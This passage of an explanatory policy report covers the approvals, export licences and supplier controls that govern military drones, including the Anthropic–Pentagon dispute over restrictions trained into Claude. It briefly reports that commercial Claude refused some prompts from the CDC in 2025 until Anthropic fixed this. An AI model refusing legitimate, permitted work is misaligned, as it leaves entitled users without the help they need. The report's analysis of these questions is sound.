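- the countermeasures expected from the enemy

If any of these differs so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved, the weapon must go through both senior reviews again. The directive does not define "substantially". A working group of officials from across the department can advise whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or agency asks.

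Once a weapon has completed its first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes, even small ones, have not weakened its safety features. A new operating state, such as an added search mode, needs its own tests. A change to the conditions under which the weapon moves between states, for example from searching to attacking, may require retesting the whole system.

### Unarmed drones and the record so far

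A surveillance drone that mislabels a bus as a missile launcher may cause the same strike as an armed drone with the same faulty software, but the directive covers only the armed drone.

American surveillance drones that use AI come under the Pentagon's general guidance on responsible AI, which has less force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to estimate how common these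 problems are. But monitoring is how the Pentagon would learn that a drone no longer works as it did when officials approved it.

It is hard to tell how well the senior reviews work. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, reported that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through one, and cited this as proof that they were demanding. Another explanation is that few weapons needed a review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental, and many other weapons fit an exemption.

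The Pentagon has since disclosed little about how it applies the policy or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revision's extra design constraints and review requirements but criticised its changes to definitions and terms.

### Airworthiness and permission to fly

A drone that has passed its weapons reviews may still be unsafe to fly. Airworthiness certification shows that its structure, engine, flight controls and data link are reliable enough for a particular kind of flying. The certificate may set limits on wind, temperature and weight, or restrict flight over populated areas. Small disposable quadcopters usually face lighter checks than large aircraft, which can kill many people in a crash.

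Failure at this stage can end a programme. Germany gave up the Euro Hawk, a surveillance version of the American Global Hawk, in 2013 after spending more than €500 million on it. Certifying it for European airspace would have cost hundreds of millions more.

The main treaty on international aviation is the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 3, it applies to civil aircraft but not to state aircraft, which include aircraft used in military, customs and police services. Because the category depends on how an aircraft is used, the Predators of US Customs and Border Protection are state aircraft even though they are unarmed and belong to a civilian agency. A company could fly a drone of the same model as a civil aircraft.

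Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids aircraft to fly without a pilot over another state's territory unless that state has given special authorisation, and requires them to keep to its terms. Because the convention as a whole covers civil aircraft, this article is best read as a rule for civil drones. Military drones come under Article 3, which forbids state aircraft to fly over or land in another state without its authorisation. In practice, both kinds of drone need the host state's consent, and the host may set conditions such as a fixed route or a ban on weapons.

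Each state writes the flight rules for its own military drones, but Article 3 of the Chicago Convention requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. In the United States, the armed services certify their own aircraft and generally need authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly drones in airspace shared with civil traffic. A military drone can fly over the high seas without anyone's consent, but the duty of due regard still applies.

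A host country can withdraw its consent abruptly, even when nothing about the drones has changed. Niger's military government revoked its defence agreement with the United States in March 2024, and by August American forces had left the drone base they had built at Agadez.

States at war do not ask the enemy for permission to enter its airspace. Article 89 preserves their freedom of action, so the legality of a Ukrainian drone strike inside Russia depends on the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. A neutral state can still refuse passage to both sides.

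### Rules of engagement and the mission order

Rules of engagement are instructions on when, where and against whom armed forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. For example, the law of war generally allows an attack on an enemy soldier at any time, but a government may order its forces to fire only after a hostile act. Some rules reserve certain decisions for a senior officer, such as whether to carry out a strike that may kill civilians.

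The mission order applies the rules to one flight. It typically sets the drone's route and height, the area, the time, the permitted targets and weapons, and what the drone should do if it loses contact. The crew can enter some of these limits as software settings, such as a line on a map or a time to turn back.

Other limits need judgement, such as a rule that allows fire only at people who show hostile intent, because someone has to interpret their behaviour. The operator of a piloted drone can do this while watching the video. For an autonomous weapon, somebody has to apply the rule before launch, perhaps by choosing an area and time in which civilians are very unlikely to be present. A more autonomous drone may therefore need a narrower mission order, even if its technical approvals are broad.

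American commanders cannot use senior approval to override limits set lower down. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Regional commanders must also use each weapon only for the purpose it was designed, tested and approved for.

### How the British system differs

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its legal reviews are a treaty obligation. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry them out. As in the United States, the public rarely sees the results.

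Britain sets out its main rules on autonomy in JSP 936, a November 2024 publication about artificial intelligence. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, summarises the standard in JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight". It also cites a broader British policy paper that refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording lets the amount of control depend on the weapon and the situation.

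The two policies cover different drones. JSP 936 governs artificial intelligence across defence, including unarmed systems, so it covers a British surveillance drone with recognition software. The American directive would exclude that drone but cover an autonomous weapon without AI, such as one that follows fixed rules to home in on radar signals. In Britain, such a weapon would still need a legal review, but JSP 936, as an AI policy, is poorly suited to regulating it.

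Britain also has a separate regulator for flight safety, the Military Aviation Authority. It was set up in 2010 after an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan that killed 14 people. The inquiry blamed organisational failures as well as technical ones. In 2025 the authority certified the Protector, a large armed drone, to fly over populated areas. The certificate concerns the risk of a crash and does not authorise firing a weapon.

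### The order to rewrite the American directive

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09, a period that ended on 3 September. It also ordered a review of the directive every year after that. CSIS notes that this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum could support either looser or tighter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost contact, so a revision that took this definition literally could restrict some of the weapons the Pentagon wants most. (The memorandum's rules for suppliers are a separate matter.)

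Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack in the hope that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. His six questions included whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

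No draft was public, so Gallego was objecting to a possible revision. He had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week. Horowitz was less worried in that article, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect the military to care about faults that endanger American troops or waste a mission. It protects civilians less, because their deaths may not make a weapon less useful to the force that fires it.

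The published text of Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that work without a human operator in the loop. It does not support a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that under the directive an operator has "always been in the loop".

Searches of the news up to 2 December 2026 found neither a revised directive nor a report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

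Congress may put parts of the directive into law, which would stop a defense secretary from changing them alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do this for the existing review process, Liang reports. The draft would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of data on failures and near misses. The office that judges whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

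Hegseth signed a separate memo on 28 September to speed up the Pentagon's approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services must use each other's earlier approvals, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the dangers of delay as well as those of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November.

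Reusing approvals can save time without reducing safety if the weapon and its surroundings are the same. It is hard to decide when they are, especially for software that engineers can retrain in a few days.

### Example: a retrained drone in a new theatre

Suppose the Pentagon has approved a US Army autonomous loitering munition to search open plains for mobile missile launchers and attack them without an operator choosing each one. Engineers now retrain its recognition software on images of forested islands, and the Army plans to send it to the Pacific. The airframe, warhead and type of target stay the same.

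| Permission | Does it still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Only in part | The findings on the warhead still apply, but the lawyers need new evidence on how well the software distinguishes targets |
| Senior approvals | Probably not | The algorithm and the environment have both changed |
| Test results | Only in part | Engineers must test the new software and check that the safety features still work |
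| Operator training | Needs an update | Crews must know what the retrained software can and cannot recognise |
| Airworthiness | Probably | The airframe and flight controls are the same, but heat, rain or salt may exceed the certificate's limits |
| Overflight and basing | No | Consent from states in the old theatre does not bind states in the new one |
| Rules of engagement and mission order | No | The commander in the new theatre must issue new ones |

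The army might dispute the second row by arguing that the algorithm is the same because the code has not changed and the drone still looks for the same launchers. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram such software on new data, which suggests its drafters expected routine updates.

But retraining changes the numerical values that determine how a neural network classifies an image. The new version may recognise launchers under trees but also mistake a fishing boat's crane for one. It may also perform worse on the open plains where the old version worked well. The earlier tests do not show how often it will make either kind of error. The move from plains to forested islands is also a change of environment, which the directive lists separately. The safer reading is that the drone needs both senior reviews again, unless the deputy secretary grants a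 waiver.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers who use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A similar record for the drone's recognition model would make the dispute easier to settle by showing reviewers what had changed. However, the instruction is mainly about AI-assisted coding and does not specify when a retrained weapon needs fresh approval.

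If the drone had no autonomous mode and an operator had to select every launcher, it would not need senior review by the three officials in either theatre. The retrained software would still need testing, and the modification would still need a legal review. If the army removed the warhead and used the drone only to look for launchers, the directive would no longer apply, even though the drone would carry the same recognition software and could make the same mistakes. The army would still need airworthiness certification, the consent of the states the drone flew over and a mission order.

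## Export licences and suppliers' terms

A government that exports a military drone usually keeps a say in who may use it and for what, and the company that runs its software or satellite link may keep one too. To enforce these limits, the government can refuse the next shipment, while the company can sometimes stop the drone from working mid-mission.

### How a state licenses an export

American drones reach foreign buyers by two main routes. In a government-to-government sale, the Pentagon buys the drone from its manufacturer and resells it. In a direct commercial sale, the manufacturer negotiates with the buyer and applies to the State Department for a licence. The application names the model, the quantity, the price, the end user and any middlemen. Officials check the names against watch lists and weigh the sale's likely effect on regional security, human rights and American control of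 the technology. They can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The US government must notify Congress of large arms sales in advance. Congress can pass a resolution to block one, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way.

As a basic end-use condition, buyers of significant military equipment sign a certificate promising not to re-export, resell or dispose of it abroad without American consent. In 2015 the United States also began requiring buyers of military drones to promise to follow international law, use armed drones only where they had a lawful basis for force, and avoid unlawful surveillance or force against their own people.

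American embassy staff check some of these promises. Under a State Department programme called Blue Lantern, they may visit a buyer before the licence is granted, before shipment or after delivery, to confirm that the buyer exists and has the goods. The Pentagon runs a similar programme, Golden Sentry, for government-to-government sales, and its inspectors count the most sensitive items by serial number. These checks are good at finding missing equipment but provide much weaker evidence of how a buyer uses it, because inspecting a drone in its hangar does not show whether it has bombed a market.

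### The missile regime's thresholds

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal 1987 agreement to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It is not a treaty, and each of its 35 member states decides on its own exports.

The strictest group in the Missile Technology Control Regime, Category I, includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members should approve these exports only rarely, under a "strong presumption of denial". They decide case by case on drones that can fly 300 kilometres but carry less than 500 kilograms. Members must consider how far a drone could fly with a lighter load, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the thresholds by quoting its range with a full one.

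The MQ-9 Reaper is well inside Category I. The US Air Force lists its payload as 1,701 kilograms and its range as about 1,850 kilometres, which are more than three times the payload threshold and six times the range threshold. China is not a member. The published payload of its Wing Loong II is 480 kilograms, just below the payload threshold. Chinese companies sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries that could not get Reapers.

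The United States has loosened its reading of the rules twice. In 2020 it decided to treat Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as part of the less restricted group. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large military drones as it reviews crewed military aircraft, rather than as missiles. The change made it easier to approve a sale of Reapers to Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100. Officials can still refuse a sale or attach conditions.

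There is a reasonable case for the change. The regime does not cover crewed fighters, though an F-16 can carry far more than a Reaper. A reusable drone also has more in common with a fighter than with a ballistic missile. But other members may reinterpret the rules for their own products, and the regime is informal, with no court to stop them.

The Category I thresholds have also never covered the drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities by the thousand. A Shahed can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead usually weighs about 50 kilograms, which is too light to qualify.

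### Diversion and the Canadian cameras

Diversion is the transfer of a weapon to a user, or for a use, that the exporting state did not authorise. Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires states that are party to the treaty to act against it. The exporting state must assess the risk before a sale and may ask for more documents, agree safeguards with the importer or refuse the sale. A party that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other states, tracing the shipment and prosecuting those responsible. The treaty does not define diversion or set a penalty.

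China and Canada are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, but Russia and Iran are not. The United States, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed it without ratifying it, and the US government announced in 2019 that it no longer intended to join. The treaty covers armed drones as combat aircraft, but many unarmed surveillance drones probably fall outside it.

One unusually well-documented diversion involved a drone's camera. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 carried a sensor turret, made in Ontario by L3Harris Wescam, that operators used to find targets and mark them with a laser. Canada had suspended new arms permits for Turkey in 2019, after Turkish forces entered northern Syria, but in 2020 it made an exception for these sensors. That September, Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan's TB2s destroyed many Armenian vehicles. Photographs of a downed drone showed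 a Wescam turret.

Canada suspended the permits within days of the first reports and, after an investigation, cancelled 29 of them in April 2021. The foreign minister, Marc Garneau, said the use of the sensors in Nagorno-Karabakh was inconsistent with Turkey's assurances. Turkey had built the TB2s and could sell them under its own law, but the Canadian permit for the camera still limited where the complete drone could go.

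The cancellation blocked future deliveries but did not disable the sensors that Azerbaijan already had, and the Turkish drone maker began fitting a Turkish turret. Canada resumed exports in 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. An exporter can therefore penalise a buyer for breaking a promise, but it usually learns of the breach after the fighting, and the penalty may lead the buyer to find another supplier.

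Exporters often announce no penalty when a buyer is suspected of passing weapons on. In 2019 the UN experts monitoring the Libyan embargo reported that Wing Loong II drones were flying in support of Khalifa Haftar. The evidence pointed to the United Arab Emirates, which had bought the type from China. In 2025 Amnesty International identified fragments of a Chinese guided bomb, of a kind that drones drop, in Sudan's Darfur region. It concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported the bomb, but the Emirates denied this. China has announced no penalty against the Emirates in either case.

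### How suppliers limit a drone after delivery

A supplier's terms sometimes exist only in the contract. The customer agrees not to use the product in certain ways. If the customer breaks that agreement, the product keeps working, and the supplier's remedy is to sue or end the contract.

Software can enforce some limits automatically. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, for years sold quadcopters that would not take off near airports. These limits stay with the drone and need no further action by the company, but a skilled user can remove them. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat. Both armies kept buying them through resellers and installing altered software.

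A supplier has more power over a drone that depends on a continuing service, such as a satellite link, a cloud server, an activation key or regular updates to its recognition software. The supplier can stop the service without touching the drone. It can also limit the service to certain places, because a satellite network can check a terminal's position before connecting it. Cutting the link affects the drone at once, while withholding spare parts or updates affects it over months.

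### Starlink and the sea drones in 2022

SpaceX, the American company run by Elon Musk, began supplying Ukraine with Starlink terminals, which connect to the internet through satellites, soon after the Russian invasion. Ukrainian forces came to rely on them. Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the Starlink antenna on a sea drone provides the operator's data link.

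In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their Starlink connection and failed to reach it. In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. By his account, Ukraine made an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, and he refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from providing the service without government approval.

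Isaacson then withdrew his claim that Musk had cut off the service during the attack. He said that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage as far as Crimea, and he and Musk now agree that Musk refused to extend it there. A sea drone that washed ashore near Sevastopol that month, apparently with a Starlink antenna, is consistent with both accounts, because it would have lost its link in either case.

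A different incident that September is better evidence of an actual shutdown. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). RBC-Ukraine, citing the same investigation, reports that employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in Daily Asian Age (2025). Reuters treats the shutdown as separate from the Crimean episode. Its sources are anonymous, and SpaceX has called the reporting inaccurate.

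SpaceX's contractual obligations were also unclear. Donors and governments had paid for many of the terminals, but the Pentagon did not announce its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023. No published agreement from 2022 obliged SpaceX to cover Crimea. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink to control attack drones and had taken steps to limit this. Part of Ukraine's drone force therefore depended on a service whose limits SpaceX could set and change.

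### The two uses Anthropic excluded

In a 2026 dispute, the American company Anthropic tried to set limits on its own government, reversing the usual position of exporter and buyer. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. Such software is trained on vast amounts of text and can write, analyse information and operate other programs. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The facts that follow come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

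Anthropic gave its military customers looser terms than the public. For example, they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

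That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. That objection was to the current model and might not apply to a better one. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly about the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use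 Claude lawfully would not protect Americans from such surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later remarked that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

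Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Formal letters followed in early March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

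### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had used two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case about Section 3252, a defence procurement law that concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The ban on the two uses was a contract term, and the company had no technical way to enforce it.

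The memo also claimed that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, Michael said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which the company's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage terms. Even so, a commander who had to call a company during an operation would depend on its decision, so the Pentagon's objection to such an arrangement was reasonable.

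On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She permanently blocked the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other designation. It refused to suspend that designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The statute in this case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, not only an adversary.

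The majority was concerned with the limits inside the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its finding that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it doing certain tasks. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions.

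Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her reading fits the law's wording better in one respect, because "sabotage" and "manipulate" suggest doing something to a product behind the customer's back. If the supplier declares a restriction before the sale, the customer knows about it and can buy something else.

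The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, but it decides how to train the next one, and training can affect a customer. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing before installation should reveal many refusals of this kind, though no test can cover every situation in a war.

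The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse (2026)) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour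 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### NSPM-11's rule against outside control

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also ensure that no one can disable, degrade or materially modify the system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

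The rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it has never done it, so a satellite operator could break it just by keeping a remote switch. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises the demand as no "kill switches", on penalty of losing the contract. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that an AI company could no longer decide on its own to withdraw a deployed model from military use.

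As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, but only if those companies have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to one year if national security requires it, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a contract term like Anthropic's. On the California court's findings, the company could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the term did not enable it to prevent any use. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is a harder case. Its refusals might "prevent use", but the government may have known about them and approved them when it bought the model. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists only disabling, degrading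 or modifying a system and omits the words about preventing its use.

The memorandum's guarantee covers American forces but not foreign armies that buy American drones. The United States may prefer to keep some control over the drones it exports. A remote switch, for example, would have let Canada disable the cameras it had exported when they were used over Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Whether suppliers should set limits

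A supplier often knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. If a company has seen its software confuse ambulances with troop carriers, a ban on using the software to select targets may save lives. The law may also lag behind the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance, so a use can be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. A supplier's control can also stop the enemy from misusing its product. In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved Starlink terminals in Ukraine, which cut off unregistered ones that Russian forces had been fitting to drones.

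One objection to letting suppliers make these decisions is that the public did not choose them to do so. Voters can remove a president and senators can question a defence secretary, but neither group has similar power over a company's chief executive. In 2022 Ukrainian commanders could not appeal Musk's decisions, whatever their merits. A company may also act out of fear for its business or under pressure from another government, and it seldom knows enough about a battle to judge how a shutdown will affect the soldiers in it.

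*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes the military version of this argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a vital product reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work.

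Thayer's argument is much stronger against a remote switch than against a term agreed in advance. A commander can plan around a known limit, just as a pilot plans around an aircraft's maximum range. If the government accepts the limit when it signs the contract, officials have made the decision, and the company has no part in any later order. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

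This reply depends on whether the customer has a real choice. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink in 2022, so SpaceX's terms worked much like orders. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, as Hegseth said, and in May 2026 his department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. It is hard to see how one supplier among many could hold a veto over the American military. The claim of a veto would be more plausible if all the leading suppliers imposed the same two exclusions.

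Fixed and published limits therefore deserve more respect than a power to intervene at will. But they still leave a company to decide questions that a legislature could settle for every supplier at once. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, or set conditions for autonomous weapons, those limits would have democratic authority and would not depend on which company won the contract.

### When a supplier switches a drone off

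Suppose a navy sends a sea drone to attack an enemy harbour, and the satellite company cuts the connection halfway. The navy's order and the legal review are still valid, and no exporting state has objected. Whether the drone was outside its licence depends on the company's terms.

If those terms excluded attacks, or excluded that stretch of sea, the navy broke them when it sent the drone, and the shutdown enforced the limit. If the terms allowed the mission, the drone was within all its permissions and the company broke its contract. Musk's account of Crimea resembles the first case, since he says the drones sailed into an area where SpaceX had never offered a service. Isaacson's original version, had it been true, would have been closer to the second. For an American drone that relied on AI, NSPM-11 would also require the company to get the government's approval before switching anything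 off.

The shutdown itself does not breach the drone's licence, because the licence limits what a user may do and does not require the drone to keep operating. A mission order also requires action, and the drone has failed to carry it out. But it failed because someone at the company decided to shut it down, and the drone has done nothing that could count as leaving its post.

A drone may drift into neutral waters or come down on a village after its supplier cuts the link, and the supplier may have no idea where it is. A supplier that keeps the power to disable a weapon therefore needs to agree in advance with the force that uses it whether the drone will return, land or make its warhead safe.

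## International rules on weapons that act without an operator

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but states have had rules for weapons that escape their users' control for more than a century. The oldest cover sea mines and torpedoes, and later ones cover landmines. In November 2026, after more than ten years of UN talks on autonomous weapons, states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

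### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters off Manchuria and Korea. Many mines broke loose, and China told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that they had killed 500 to 600 of its civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which sets out when such weapons must become harmless:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
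- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it misses its target.

The convention allows weapons to operate without constant human control. An anchored mine may stay armed while unattended because the mooring keeps it in a place its users know. The crew of a 1907 warship could not steer a torpedo after firing it, but it ran for only a few minutes towards a ship that a person had chosen. Makers have to build in a mechanism that disarms the weapon when the mooring breaks or the torpedo misses, since nobody can then do it by hand.

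Russia never joined the convention, though naval lawyers generally treat its core rules as customary law, which binds all states. In March 2022 Turkish divers disarmed a mine drifting near the Bosphorus. Russia said Ukrainian mines had broken loose, and Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift. The rules are hard to enforce when nobody admits to laying the mine.

### Landmines that expire

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its amended mines protocol of 1996 requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows them up after a set time. It also requires a backup self-deactivation feature, usually a battery that runs down and leaves the mine unable to explode.

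The protocol allows at most 10 percent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand to still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters and activates 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and no more than ten may still work after 120 days.

An army that places anti-personnel mines without scattering them can leave out these mechanisms if it marks, fences and guards the minefield, and clears it before leaving. The protocol excuses the army from guarding the mines if an enemy attack drives it out, but makes no such exception for scattered mines.

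Both treaties rest on the principle that whoever releases a weapon must ensure that it becomes harmless once control ends. Guards, a mooring or a timer can provide that control. The principle is an inference from rules about particular weapons, and neither treaty applies it to drones. The time limits would also need to change for drones, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach another city in the time a mine may drift a few kilometres.

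### How the rules on attack apply

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break the rules.

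The law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the *Rolling text* (2025) specifies. Diplomats discussed this draft, from the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), in 2026. The commander who launches a drone, rather than the drone itself, therefore has to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage in advance, and has to know enough about the drone and the area to do so.

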